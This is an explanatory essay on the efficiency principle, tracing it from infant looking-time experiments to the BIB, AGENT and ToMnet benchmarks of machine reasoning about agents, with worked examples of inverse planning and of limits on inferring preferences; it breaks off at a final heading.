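# The efficiency principle in infant-inspired benchmarks of reasoning about agents

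## From infant looking times to machine surprise scores

The efficiency principle is the assumption that an agent reaches its goal with the least effort its surroundings allow. Developmental psychologists took it up in the 1990s to explain why infants expect a moving figure to go around a wall in its way but straight ahead when nothing blocks it. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) and *AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) turned the infant experiments into tests for machine-learning models. Their videos show a simple shape, the agent, moving to an object, usually by the route that takes the least effort, because the designers' software steers it that way. In some videos, the shape makes a needless detour. Researchers count a model as surprised if its prediction error is larger for the detour than for the direct route.

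The reason for that surprise is harder to determine. The model may have inferred which object the agent was trying to reach, and the detour may conflict with that goal. Or it may have learned from thousands of training videos that shapes on this kind of screen take short routes to objects. The same uncertainty can arise for any observer, meaning any infant, adult or model that watches an agent and forms expectations about it, and the experiments on infants came before those on models.

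### The jumping circle

Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, showed one-year-olds a computer animation of two circles with a barrier between them. The small circle approached the barrier, jumped over it and came to rest against the large circle. The infants watched this event repeatedly until their interest dropped, a procedure called habituation. *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions* (Liu and Spelke, 2017) describes one version of this procedure, in which a trial ends when the infant has looked away for two seconds or watched for sixty seconds in total, and the test phase begins once looking time over the latest three trials falls below half that of the first three.

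For the test, the experimenters removed the barrier. In one test event, the small circle jumped as before, although there was no longer anything to jump over. In the other, it moved to the large circle in a straight line, which the infants had not seen it do. Bored infants usually look longer at something new. If they had attended only to how the movement looked, they should have looked longer at the straight path, but they looked longer at the jump.

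To check whether infants simply prefer watching jumps, the experimenters showed a second group the same jumps during habituation, but with no barrier between the circles. *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal* (Premack and Premack, 1997) reports that this group looked about equally long at both test events, so a preference for jumps cannot explain the first group's result. Only the position of the obstacle differed between the groups, and this determined whether the jump served any purpose. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) reports the same pattern in nine-month-olds.

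Gergely and colleagues concluded that the infants had identified the small circle's goal and judged whether its movements were a rational way of reaching it. They called this taking the "intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting something's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

### Action, goal and constraints

In *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), Csibra and Gergely, two members of the 1995 team, offered a simpler description. They distinguished two kinds of explanation, using the question of why the chicken crossed the road. The answer "to get to the other side" mentions only a state of the world that comes after the action, while "it wanted to be on the other side" attributes a desire to the chicken. They proposed that infants begin with explanations of the first kind, and they called this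 way of interpreting behaviour the teleological stance. An observer who takes this stance relates an action, a goal and the physical constraints to one another, and needs no theory of what the agent believes.

The efficiency principle links the three elements. *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (Gergely and Csibra, 2003) calls it the principle of rational action and states it as the assumption that actions bring about goals by "the most efficient means available". On this account, the end of a movement counts as its goal only if the movement was an efficient way to get there. This explains why the control group carried no expectation into the test. Those infants had seen a jump over nothing, which is a poor way to reach a neighbouring circle, so they had no grounds for treating contact as the goal. Premack and Premack accept that the infants in the experiment attributed a goal, but they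 take the shortest path as a sign of motor competence, with no role for rationality.

If the teleological account is right, an observer who knows any two of the three elements can infer the third. The original experiment covers one of the three cases. The observer knows that the goal is contact and that the barrier is gone, and should therefore expect the agent to move in a straight line. Csibra describes experiments with 12-month-olds on the other two cases.

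In the experiment on inferring a goal, infants watched a large ball follow a small one. The small ball went through a narrow gap between two barriers, the large ball went round them, and the infants never saw a catch. One group then saw a wider gap and looked longer when the large ball still took the detour than when it followed the small ball through. Another group saw the area the balls had been heading towards, where the small ball stopped. They looked longer when the large ball travelled past it and left than when it stopped alongside. Both results are consistent with the infants having inferred that the large ball was trying to catch the small one.

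The experiment on inferring a constraint used the jump again, but with a screen hiding the space under its highest point. When the experimenters removed the screen, infants looked longer if the space was empty than if it held an obstacle. Since no law of physics requires an obstacle there, observers have reason to expect one only if they assume the ball was taking an efficient path.

Csibra and Gergely (2007) argue in *'Obsessed with goals'* that observers need to assume efficiency because inferring a goal from an action is an inverse problem with too many solutions. Somebody who pours water into a cup may be filling the cup, emptying the bottle, cooling the cup or measuring the water. Predicting actions from a goal is similarly open-ended, since anyone who wants coffee could begin by planting a coffee bush. Assuming efficiency cuts the candidates down to a manageable few, and it will give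 the right answer as long as real agents mostly conserve effort. Csibra and Gergely contrast this reasoning with a simpler mechanism, a stored association between an action and its usual effect. The association is quick to use and involves no calculation of effort, but it offers no prediction when the agent has to do something the observer has never seen it do.

### The same toy or the same place

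In the jumping-circle study there was only one thing to approach. The psychologist Amanda Woodward's 1998 reaching study tested whether infants who see an agent go to an object tie the action to the object or to its location.

In her design, an infant watches a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys, such as a ball on the left rather than a bear on the right. The experimenter then swaps the toys. In one test event, the hand reaches right, along a new path, for the same ball. In the other, it reaches left as before and takes the bear. Infants of five and nine months looked longer at the reach for the bear, even though the arm's movement was familiar. Gandhi and colleagues take this to suggest that the infants expected the hand to keep reaching for a preferred object, wherever it was. In another version of the experiment, an inanimate object about the size of an arm touched the toy instead,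 and nine-month-olds did not show this pattern.

Both reaches in this study are direct, so an observer who knew only that agents take short paths would have no reason to expect one over the other. Success therefore requires some memory of what the hand reached for earlier. However, Csibra points out that infants could produce the result by telling one end state from another, without understanding that the hand reached *in order to* get the ball.

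A later experiment by Woodward and Jessica Sommerville, which Csibra also describes, combined the two concerns. Twelve-month-olds watched a hand touch one of two transparent boxes, open it and take out the toy inside. After the experimenters swapped the toys, the infants looked longer when the hand went to the same box as before, which now held the other toy. This effect disappeared when the toys had stood in front of the boxes during habituation, so that opening a box did not help the hand get a toy.

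### Turning surprise into a number

All these experiments use violation of expectation, a method that compares an observer's surprise at an expected outcome with its surprise at an unexpected one. Researchers use looking time as a proxy for surprise in infants, and the size of prediction errors in models. Ideally, the unexpected outcome looks more like what came before (the old jump, the old arm movement), so that a simple preference for novelty would make infants look longer at the expected one.

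Much of the method comes from *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), in which Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues trained a neural network, the ToMnet, on the behaviour of agents in gridworlds, small maps of squares with walls and coloured objects. The network condenses an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers and uses it to predict what that agent will do on a new map, with no hand-written model of rational planning.

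BIB also uses a grid, seen from above, on which plain geometric shapes represent the agents and objects. Its tasks include versions of both the jumping-circle study and the reaching study. AGENT consists of 3D animations in which a sphere, cone or cube encounters walls, ramps, platforms and chasms. Shu and colleagues grouped the animations into four scenarios: preferences between objects, efficient action, hidden obstacles, and trade-offs between an object's appeal and the effort of getting to it.

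Each BIB episode opens with eight familiarisation trials, videos that show how one agent behaves. They serve roughly the same purpose as habituation, but their number is fixed, whereas habituation continues until the infant loses interest. In the efficiency task, the agent goes round a barrier to reach its object in all eight trials. The designers then remove or reposition the barrier, and the agent takes either an efficient path through the new layout (expected) or an inefficient one, such as an exact repeat of its earlier curved path (unexpected). AGENT works in a similar way but with fewer opening videos, one in most scenarios and four in the trade-off scenario.

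A BIB model predicts the next video frame, or the agent's next move, at each step. Gandhi and colleagues use the largest error in the test video as the model's surprise, because averaging over the steps consistently gave lower scores. For AGENT, a model predicts the agent's whole path, and its surprise is the distance between that prediction and the path in the video.

The final score is paired accuracy, the share of outcome pairs in which the model is more surprised by the unexpected outcome. Shu and colleagues write it for a set of N₊ surprising and N₋ expected videos that share the same familiarisation:

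paired accuracy = (number of pairs in which r₊ > r₋) ÷ (N₊ × N₋)

Here r₊ is the model's surprise at a surprising video and r₋ its surprise at an expected one. A model that guesses gets 50%. Both videos come from the same episode, so a cluttered layout or another unrelated source of difficulty need not lower the score if it raises both values equally. The score also does not depend on the size of the gap. An error of 0.31 on the detour against 0.30 on the direct path scores the same as 0.90 against 0.30.

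To check their pairs on people, Shu and colleagues recruited 300 adults to rate a quarter of the test videos for surprise from 0 to 100. The average rating was higher for the surprising video than for the expected one in every rated pair, and a typical single rater scored about 91% on the paired measure. Gandhi and colleagues left the corresponding check with infants to later work.

Infants and models also have different experience before the test. Infants have spent months among people before they come to the laboratory. Gandhi and colleagues give models 28,000 background training episodes as a generous substitute for the few minutes in which an infant gets used to the display. All of these episodes end in an expected outcome, and AGENT's 1,920 training trials likewise contain only expected test videos.

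### Two readings of a pass

High paired accuracy on the efficiency task has two possible explanations. The model may be performing goal inference, which means it works out from an agent's past behaviour what the agent is trying to reach and uses that to predict what the agent will do in a new situation. Or it may have an efficient-motion expectation, which means it has learned that moving shapes take short, unobstructed routes to objects but keeps no record of what any particular agent wants. Liu and Spelke raise a similar possibility for the original infant results, which could also come from a few general rules, such as that agents move straight to a goal when nothing blocks them.

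In one BIB test video, the barrier is gone but the agent still follows its old curved path. A model that infers goals uses the eight familiarisation trials to identify the agent's goal, finds the most efficient route to it in the new layout, and registers a large error when the agent leaves that route. A model that only predicts efficient motion would not need these trials. It would predict a straight path to the object from the test video alone, and its error would jump at the same moment.

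## How the simulated agents come to move efficiently

A model can learn to expect efficient motion only if the agents in its training data move efficiently. The designers' descriptions of their software mostly show whether they do. In the main ToMnet experiment on goals, a planning algorithm computes every path. In AGENT, the paths follow hand-written motion rules. BIB's designers name no algorithm, but their training set also contains only agents that act sensibly.

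### Optimal planners on small maps

To find out whether a network could learn to infer goals, Rabinowitz and colleagues placed agents on 11-by-11 grids, with up to four walls and four coloured objects in random positions. Stepping onto an object earned the agent a reward and ended the episode. Otherwise, the episode ended after 31 steps.

Each agent had its own four rewards, one per object. Rabinowitz and colleagues drew them from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces lists of positive numbers that add up to 1. Its concentration parameter, α, controls how evenly that total is divided. They set α to 0.01, which usually makes the division very uneven, so a typical agent valued one object at almost 1 and the other three at almost 0. Each move carried a penalty of 0.01, and walking into a wall carried a penalty of 0.05.

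The agents planned their routes by value iteration, a standard method for finding the best course of action when the planner knows the rules of its environment. It gives every square a value: the total reward, minus costs, that the agent can still collect from there if it acts as well as possible. The values have to satisfy this equation:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + V(s′) ]

Here s is the agent's current square, a is a move, r(s, a) is the reward for that move minus its cost, and s′ is the square the agent reaches by making it. V is zero once the episode is over. The algorithm starts with a guess, such as zero for every square, and recalculates all the values from the equation until they stop changing.

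Suppose the favourite object is worth 1 and the others nothing. In the first round, the squares next to the favourite get a value of 0.99, which is the reward minus a penalty of 0.01 for one move. In the second round, the squares two moves away get 0.98, and each later round extends the values one move further. The moves have to go around walls, so a square right behind a wall has a low value if the way round is long. The agent repeatedly steps to the neighbouring square with the highest value, which takes it to the object by a shortest route.

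The agents move efficiently only because each move carries a penalty of 0.01, so every needless step makes a route worse. Rabinowitz and colleagues used a discount factor of 1, which means a reward is worth the same however late it arrives. Without the penalty, a winding route would have been as good as a direct one, provided the agent arrived before time ran out.

The agents could take different paths to the same object and still move efficiently. They could not move diagonally, so on an open map ten equally short routes lead to an object three squares to the right and two squares up. When several moves were equally good, the agents picked one at random.

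The agents would go round nearer objects to reach their favourite. Even 31 steps reduced the reward by only 0.31, so an object worth almost 1 justified any walk that the time limit allowed. If walls made the favourite unreachable, an agent's best plan was to take an object it could reach quickly, because this ended the episode and stopped the step penalties. A model that predicted short routes but kept no record of the agent's favourite would often be unable to identify which of the four objects the agent was heading for.

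### Where the ToMnet can store what it learns

The ToMnet consists of three networks, which Rabinowitz and colleagues trained together:

- The **character network** reads the agent's past episodes. It converts each one into a list of numbers and adds the lists up to form a single description of the agent, the character embedding. For the planning agents, this description was only two or eight numbers long.
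- The **mental-state network** reads what the agent has done so far in the current episode, along with the character embedding, and produces a second description. Rabinowitz and colleagues left this network out for the planning agents, because the ToMnet had to make its predictions at the start of a new map, when there were no earlier steps to read.
- The **prediction network** combines these descriptions with the current map. It outputs a probability for each possible next move, the probability that the agent will end up at each object, and a map of the squares that the agent is likely to visit.

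Rabinowitz and colleagues distinguish between knowledge in the network's weights and knowledge in the embedding. The weights are the same for every agent and hold what the network has learned about the training population as a whole, while the embedding changes from one agent to the next. All the planning agents are efficient, so the weights can hold the expectation that agents take short routes. The agents have different favourites, so information about a particular agent's favourite can reach the prediction network only through the embedding.

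In one experiment, the ToMnet received a single move from each of zero to ten past episodes of an agent. Even with no past episodes, it predicted the agent's next move better than chance. It predicted that agents would leave corners and take the only object within reach, but it did not favour any particular object overall. When it was given past moves, its predictions shifted towards the agent's preferred object. A plot of the two-number embeddings of 100 agents also showed which object each agent preferred.

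This network had therefore learned to expect every agent to move efficiently and to track each agent's goals. The training data strongly encouraged both, since neither was enough alone to predict these agents. But the test maps came from the same generator as the training maps, and the agents on them were also optimal planners, so the experiment does not show how the network would have responded to an unnecessary detour.

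Rabinowitz and colleagues chose optimal planners for this experiment, but they state that their method does not assume agents act optimally. They also trained ToMnets on random agents, agents with a much higher penalty for moving, and agents controlled by neural networks.

### BIB's training set

BIB's agents live on a grid of 10 by 10 squares and can move in eight directions, including diagonally. In an early version of their paper, Gandhi and colleagues say they assume that an agent can see the whole grid, even over the walls. Under this assumption, the layout alone determines the best route, so an observer can judge the agent's efficiency without attributing any beliefs to it, as in the teleological stance. If an agent could fail to notice a gap in a wall, it might have a good reason to go the long way round, and the observer would have to consider what it knew.

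Gandhi and colleagues explain how they sampled the positions of barriers, agents and objects, but they do not name the procedure that finds the agents' paths. They say the background training data come from "a reliable expert", which in machine learning means a demonstrator that performs the task competently, as the agents in the four background tasks do.

| Background task | Episodes | What the agent does |
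|---|---|---|
| Single object | 10,000 | Travels to the only object, whose location varies, and goes round any barriers |
| No-navigation preference | 10,000 | Consistently picks the same one of two objects, both very close to its starting point |
| Single object, multiple agents | 4,000 | Moves to a single object close by; at some point in the episode, a new agent takes over |
| Agent-blocked instrumental action | 4,000 | Uses a key to remove a green barrier that confines it, then travels to the object |

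Each episode has nine trials, so the set contains 252,000 trials. None is meant to show a needless detour, since the designers included only expected outcomes and drew the familiarisation trials from the same distribution as the test trials. In the instrumental task, the agent goes to a key before the object, but it cannot get out without the key, so the trip is part of the most efficient way to reach its goal.

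The table also shows that little of this training depends on knowing the individual agent. Gandhi and colleagues note that only the preference task requires a model to use the familiarisation trials. The other 18,000 episodes have a single goal object on the screen, and the test video alone is enough to predict where the agent will go. In the preference task, the objects are so close to the agent that it has hardly any route to plan. Training therefore never combines a choice between objects with much route planning.

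BIB's designers deliberately separated navigation from preferences in the background episodes to see whether a model could combine what it had learned about each. They did not expect these episodes to be enough for a genuine understanding of agents, and they allow models to have other training or built-in knowledge. Training a model on the background episodes alone therefore tests what those episodes can teach, under conditions that make it easy to learn about efficient movement and harder to learn about goals.

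### BIB's five evaluation tasks

For each evaluation task, Gandhi and colleagues generated 1,000 episodes with two outcomes each. Three of the tasks are mainly about which object an agent will approach:

- **Preference.** This is BIB's version of Woodward's reaching study. The two objects trade places before the test, and a model should expect the agent to follow its favourite.
- **Multi-agent.** After the familiarisation trials, either the familiar agent or a newcomer approaches the object that the familiar agent had passed over. This should be more surprising when the familiar agent does it, because nothing is known about the newcomer's tastes.
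- **Inaccessible goal.** The agent approaches the object it had passed over, either while barriers enclose its favourite or while the favourite is still within reach. Only the second case calls for surprise.

The designers laid out these episodes so that preferred objects were not consistently nearer to the agent or farther away. Otherwise, a model could have scored well by expecting agents to go to the nearer object.

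The **instrumental-action** task concerns a different form of efficiency, avoiding unnecessary actions. During familiarisation, a green barrier blocks the way to the object, so the agent fetches a key, removes the barrier and then goes to the object. At test, the barrier may be missing, present but not in the way, or still blocking the object. Fetching the key wastes effort in the first two cases.

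Gandhi and colleagues worked out which shortcuts would fail on this task. A model that always predicts that the agent will fetch the key will be wrong when the barrier is missing or doesn't block the way. If it predicts this only when it detects a barrier, it will still be wrong when the barrier doesn't block the way. A model that always predicts that the agent will go straight to the object will be wrong only when the barrier blocks the way. Predicting efficient motion can therefore give the right answer in two of the three situations, even if the model has learned nothing about keys.

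The fifth task, efficient action, has three sub-tests. In the *path control*, the unexpected outcome is an exact repeat of the old curved path. A model that expects the agent to repeat itself will get this wrong. But the old path also takes longer than the efficient one, so a model could pass by treating long journeys as surprising.

The *time control* removes duration as a cue to which video is unexpected. The object starts closer to the agent in the unexpected video than in the expected one, and the roundabout path to the near object takes as long as the efficient path to the far one.

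A model could still pass both sub-tests by expecting every agent to be efficient, whatever the agent did before. The *irrational agent* sub-test addresses this possibility, using the same logic as the control group in the jumping-circle study. At test, the agent takes an inefficient path in both videos, but the familiarisation differs. In one case, the agent has spent eight trials going efficiently around barriers, while in the other it has followed the same curved paths with no barrier in the way. The detour should be surprising only if the agent was efficient before. Gandhi and colleagues point out that a model that ignores the familiarisation trials will fail, since it has no basis for treating the two agents differently.

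In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) showed infants an inefficient agent made in the same way. They only removed the obstacles that were present during familiarisation and gave the agent and object new shapes and colours. No faulty planner produced the irrational agent's paths, which would be perfectly efficient if the obstacles were still there.

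The comparison between efficient and inefficient agents is carefully controlled, because both make the same movements and differ only in how those movements relate to their surroundings. BIB's irrational agents are therefore irrational only in avoiding walls that do not exist. They do not wander, overshoot the object or turn back halfway.

None of these agents appears in the background training, so a model trained only on those episodes is first shown an inefficient agent in the evaluation. If it fails the irrational-agent sub-test, it may be unable to use an agent's past behavior to work out what to expect. It may also have had no chance to learn that agents can differ in efficiency, because they never did in training. The sub-test alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

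### Hand-written paths in AGENT

Agents in AGENT's 3D world can jump and climb as well as walk, so they have more ways to reach an object. For each video, Shu and colleagues' software samples a scene that fits the trial type, including the obstacles and their sizes, the colours and shapes, and the starting positions. It builds this scene in a 3D simulator and gives the agent a random preference among the objects. The agent then follows what they call "hand-crafted motion heuristics". These are predefined waypoints for an obstacle of a given type and size, each with an action, such as walking, jumping or climbing, that takes the agent there.

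In the ToMnet gridworlds, the designers set a penalty for each move and let an algorithm find the best route. In AGENT, the designers chose the route directly. Whether jumping over a wall is efficient depends on how tiring the jump is compared with walking around the wall, and AGENT's motion rules imply an answer without assigning it a number. The adult ratings described above offer some evidence that ordinary viewers share the designers' sense of effort.

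The benchmark contains 8,400 videos, each between 5.6 and 25.2 seconds long. Shu and colleagues combined them into 3,360 trials: 1,920 for training, 480 for validation and 960 for testing. The test trials form 480 pairs. As in BIB, no training trial shows an agent taking a wasteful route to its goal.

Each of the four scenarios relies on efficiency in its own way.

**Goal preferences.** The agent chooses between two objects and should make the same choice again at test. In some familiarisation videos, it must overcome a harder obstacle to reach the object it chooses. Choosing that object despite the obstacle is evidence of a preference only if the agent would otherwise avoid the effort.

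In two of the four trial types, the agent's preferred object is also easier to reach at test than the other object. A model that predicts that agents will save effort will give the right answer in these trials, even without information about which object this agent prefers. In the other two types, both objects take the same effort to reach at test, so the model needs the familiarisation video to predict the agent's choice.

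**Action efficiency** is AGENT's version of the jumping circle. At test, the agent's old route may no longer be the best one. The five trial types differ in what has happened to the obstacle.

**Unobserved constraints.** The agent jumps or curves on its way to an object, but a screen hides the middle of its path. When the screen falls, the expected video shows an obstacle that justifies the agent's route. The surprising video shows either no obstacle or one that does not justify the effort, such as a wall with a doorway in it. The model has to assume that the agent moves efficiently and infer the hidden surroundings from its path, as infants did in the hidden-obstacle experiment that Csibra describes.

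**Cost-reward trade-offs.** Four familiarisation videos show how much effort the agent will make for each of two objects. For object A, it gets past an obstacle of medium difficulty but gives up at a hard one. For object B, it gets past an easy obstacle but does not attempt a medium one. If the agent acts only when the reward R is worth the cost C, the videos imply the following:

C(medium) ≤ R(A) < C(hard)

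C(easy) ≤ R(B) < C(medium)

It follows that R(A) > R(B), so the agent should go to A when both objects are available. This inference depends on the videos in which the agent gives up. Those videos come closer than any others in the training data to showing an agent fail to reach an object, but the agent is not being inefficient, because reaching the object would take more effort than the reward justifies. In one of the scenario's two trial types, B has a harder obstacle in front of it at test, so a model can again get the right answer by predicting that the agent will take the easier option.

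AGENT has no counterpart to BIB's irrational agent. The agent in its familiarisation videos is always efficient, so a model that assumes every agent is efficient will never lose points for it.

### What a model could learn from these videos

Agents move efficiently throughout the training data of both benchmarks and in the ToMnet experiment with planning agents, so a model could learn from these examples to expect efficient movement. Training reduces the networks' prediction errors, and a network that expects agents to take low-effort routes will make smaller errors. Training therefore probably pushes the networks toward that expectation.

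But the same videos could teach a network several different things. Liu and Spelke distinguish three possible reasons why infants might expect efficient action. An observer might be sensitive to specific features of how agents move, such as a tendency to travel in straight lines. It might extrapolate from the past, expecting an agent that has taken the shortest path to an object to do so again. Or it might hold what they call an "overhypothesis", a general assumption from which many narrower expectations follow, in this case that agents minimise the cost of their actions. Liu and Spelke argue that, of the three, only the overhypothesis can account for infants' expectations.

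BIB's background episodes give a model little basis for learning one of these rather than another. The effort of moving on the grid depends mostly on distance, so a model can do well by learning about path length, without any wider notion of effort. AGENT is more demanding, because an agent that jumps over a wall or climbs a ramp is doing more than taking a short, clear path. But the same motion rules apply to every obstacle of a given type and size, so a network could memorise which movement goes with which obstacle and still be unable to compare how much effort the movements take.

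In BIB's single-object task, for instance, any of the three would lead a model to predict the same path around a barrier, as would goal inference, and the training error would be equally low in every case.

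## What a correct surprise judgement can prove in principle

Researchers calculate a model's surprise from its predictions, so a surprise score can distinguish two kinds of observer only on videos where their predictions differ. We can identify these videos in BIB by comparing an imaginary observer that infers goals with one that only expects efficient motion.

### Inferring a goal from a single step

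The goal-inferring observer uses inverse planning, which means it asks which goal would lead a planner to act as the agent did. To answer this, it needs a rule for how likely each move is under each goal. A standard choice is the softmax rule, also called Boltzmann rationality, which Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, use in a model built for BIB:

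P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

Here s is the agent's position and a is a possible move. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing the values by their sum over all possible moves turns them into probabilities. Q(s, a) is minus the total cost of reaching the goal if the agent makes move a first and then takes the lowest-cost route. The efficiency parameter, β, sets how strongly the agent favours lower-cost moves. At β = 0 all moves are equally likely, and at a large positive β the agent almost always makes the lowest-cost one. At a negative β it favours higher-cost moves.

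Once the agent has moved, the observer updates its view of the goal, g, with Bayes' rule:

P(g | a, s) ∝ P(a | s, g) × P(g)

P(g) is the probability the observer gave to goal g beforehand, and P(a | s, g) is the softmax probability that an agent with that goal makes move a.

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with object A two steps to its left and object B four steps to its right. Each step costs 1. The total cost of reaching each object depends on the first step:

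| Goal | Cost if the first step is left | Cost if the first step is right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 4 |

The agent steps right. At β = 1, an agent that wants B makes this move with probability e⁻⁴ ÷ (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) = 0.88. An agent that wants A makes it with probability e⁻⁴ ÷ (e⁻⁴ + e⁻²) = 0.12. If the observer thought both goals equally likely at the start, the probability that the goal is B is now 0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 0.12) = 0.88.

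At β = 0, both kinds of agent step right half the time, so the probability of B stays at 0.50. At β = −1, the two likelihoods swap and the probability of B falls to 0.12, which makes A the better guess. The agent took the same step in all three cases, so the goal the observer infers depends on the assumption about efficiency.

This dependence remains however long the observer watches. Each further step towards B multiplies the odds in favour of B by e^(2β). After two steps, the probability of B is 0.98 at β = 1 and 0.02 at β = −1. An observer that began undecided between these two values of β would still give B a probability of 0.50 after watching the agent walk most of the way there.

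The size of β matters much less than its sign. After one step, the probability of B is 0.73 at β = 0.5 and 0.998 at β = 3, so an observer with either value would bet on B. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a more general result. If an observer knows an agent's complete behaviour and uses the softmax rule to infer its rewards, it ranks all the agent's possible courses of action correctly even with the wrong positive value for β. Any other error in the rule can make this ranking wrong.

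If the observer only needs to know which courses of action are best, it can tolerate more departures from the softmax rule, as long as the best move remains the most likely one in every position. BIB's irrational agent violates even this condition, because it reliably detours around a wall that isn't there.

### An observer with no memory

The second observer remembers nothing about the agent and predicts that it will take the shortest open route to the nearest object it can reach. This is a simple form of the efficient-motion expectation.

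In the corridor, the nearest-object observer predicts a step to the left, towards A, so the step to the right surprises it. After two steps to the right, the agent is four steps from A and two from B, and this observer also predicts B, but only because B is now nearer. If the agent reaches B and then starts another trial from the original spot, the nearest-object observer predicts A again. The goal-inferring observer now gives a step to the right a probability of 0.88, provided it assumes that β = 1 and that agents keep their goals between trials.

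### The two observers on BIB's tasks

The path control and time control seem to contain only one object. Gandhi and colleagues do not state the number, but they refer to the agent's "goal object" in the singular, and in the time control they vary how far away it is. With one object, the goal-inferring observer is certain of the goal before the agent moves, and Bayes' rule leaves that belief unchanged. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise note that a shift in beliefs about the goal cannot reveal an implausible video "when there is only one goal". The two observers therefore react in the same way to a detour, and each would score 100%.

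The table below gives rough scores for the nearest-object observer. They assume that the preferred object is nearer in half the layouts, that chance decides the result when both videos are equally surprising, and that the observer doesn't count the key as an object.

| BIB task | What the goal-inferring observer expects | What the nearest-object observer expects | Score of the nearest-object observer |
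|---|---|---|---|
| Path control, time control | Shortest route to the object | The same | 100% |
| Preference | The agent's favourite | The nearer object | About 50% |
| Multi-agent | The favourite for the familiar agent, either object for a newcomer | The nearer object for both | About 50% |
| Inaccessible goal | The favourite, unless barriers enclose it | The nearer object within reach | About 75% |
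| Irrational agent | Efficiency only from an agent that was efficient before | Efficiency from both | About 50% |
| Instrumental action, barrier missing or harmless | Straight to the object | The same | 100% |
| Instrumental action, barrier blocking | The key first | Nothing, as no route is open | Undefined |

The nearest-object observer can score well above chance on the inaccessible-goal task with no record of what any agent wants. When barriers enclose the agent's favourite object, only the other object is within reach, so the observer correctly predicts that the agent will go there. When both are within reach and the agent goes to the one it used to pass over, the observer is surprised only if the favourite was nearer. It therefore gives the right answer in half the pairs and a tie in the rest, for a score of about 75%.

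To pass the irrational-agent task, an observer must remember how efficiently an agent moved, but not what its goal was. A version of the nearest-object observer that tallied each agent's needless detours would pass. By contrast, an observer could pass the preference task by remembering which object the agent touched before, without any notion of an efficient route.

The preference and multi-agent tasks therefore most directly require a record of which object an agent wants. A high average score on the efficiency tasks is only weak evidence that a model has such a record.

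### Why behaviour alone does not fix a goal

In the corridor, the observer had to assume a value for β. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* whether an observer could work out both an agent's goals and its rationality from behaviour without that assumption.

In this model, an agent consists of a reward function, R, and a planner, p. The reward function contains everything the agent wants. The planner, which includes all of the agent's biases and mistakes, turns a reward function into a policy, π, which is a rule for what to do in every situation. The observer already knows the policy perfectly and looks for pairs of planner and reward function that produce it, so that p(R) = π.

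Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the given policy π. An agent that walks to B might want A, or nothing at all, if its planner makes it walk to B regardless.

Such a planner sounds contrived, and the usual remedy is Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then construct several absurd pairs that are nearly as short as the shortest possible one:

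- **No wants.** The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner outputs the policy anyway.
- **Perfect rationality.** The agent gets a reward of 1 for each move that it in fact makes and 0 for any other. On this account, it wants to make exactly these moves and never makes a mistake.
- **Perfect perversity.** The rewards are the negative of those in the previous case, and the planner picks the move with the lowest reward.

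Any program for a correct pair can be extended to produce any of the three absurd pairs, because applying p to R gives the policy and a few more lines turn the policy into the absurd pair. The shortest program for each absurd pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program for a correct one.

The same trick works on the explanation people would consider reasonable. Let −p be a planner that reverses the sign of every reward before it plans. If it is given the reversed rewards, −R, the two reversals cancel out and the behaviour is exactly the same. An agent that competently pursues what it wants therefore behaves just like one that hates those same things but is incompetent at avoiding them, and the two descriptions are about equally long.

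Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the reasonable explanation of human behaviour is considerably longer than the absurd ones. It would have to specify the strength of every bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They present this as a conjecture, and it is the weaker part of their case, because human behaviour is itself complicated and a complicated explanation might still be the shortest way to generate it.

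Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about the planner or the rewards that observation alone cannot supply. They infer that people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. The efficiency principle is a good example of such a shared assumption.

### Replies to the theorem

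Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, accept the theorem and look for modest assumptions that would avoid it. They first assume that an agent plans in the same way in similar environments. This is not enough, because the perverse agent with reversed rewards also plans consistently and behaves the same as the original agent in all of them. They find that the observer can rule out the reversal either by also assuming that the agent is close to optimal or by starting with some tasks where it knows the agent's rewards. They then try to learn the planner from data.

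BIB's background training comes close to the second of these. The agent has only one object to pursue in each of the 10,000 single-object episodes, so a model that treats the object as the goal can learn how agents travel to goals. It could then use this knowledge to infer the goal when there are two objects. But the model still has to treat the object as something the agent wants to reach, and video alone can't establish that.

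Armstrong quotes another reply, from a commenter called Veedrac, in a later post, *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. Veedrac accepted that simplicity cannot separate the two pairs as mathematical functions, but argued that a physical person who competently pursues good outcomes could still be simpler than one who incompetently pursues bad ones. People are not arbitrary programs, and their emotions and mental states might provide evidence that their behaviour does not.

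Armstrong replied that an agent's having certain preferences is an interpretation that an observer adopts for some purpose, much like Dennett's intentional stance, and not a fact about the agent. Veedrac still disagreed and compared preferences to temperature, which people can measure on many numerical scales even though some things really are hotter than others.

Veedrac's position is easier to defend for simulated agents. Rabinowitz and colleagues gave each of their planning agents four rewards and a planning algorithm, and anyone who reads the program can see both. So, in a plain sense, an agent "really" favours one object. But the ambiguity remains for a model that receives only the agent's movements and has no access to the program.

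### What the theorem means for these benchmarks

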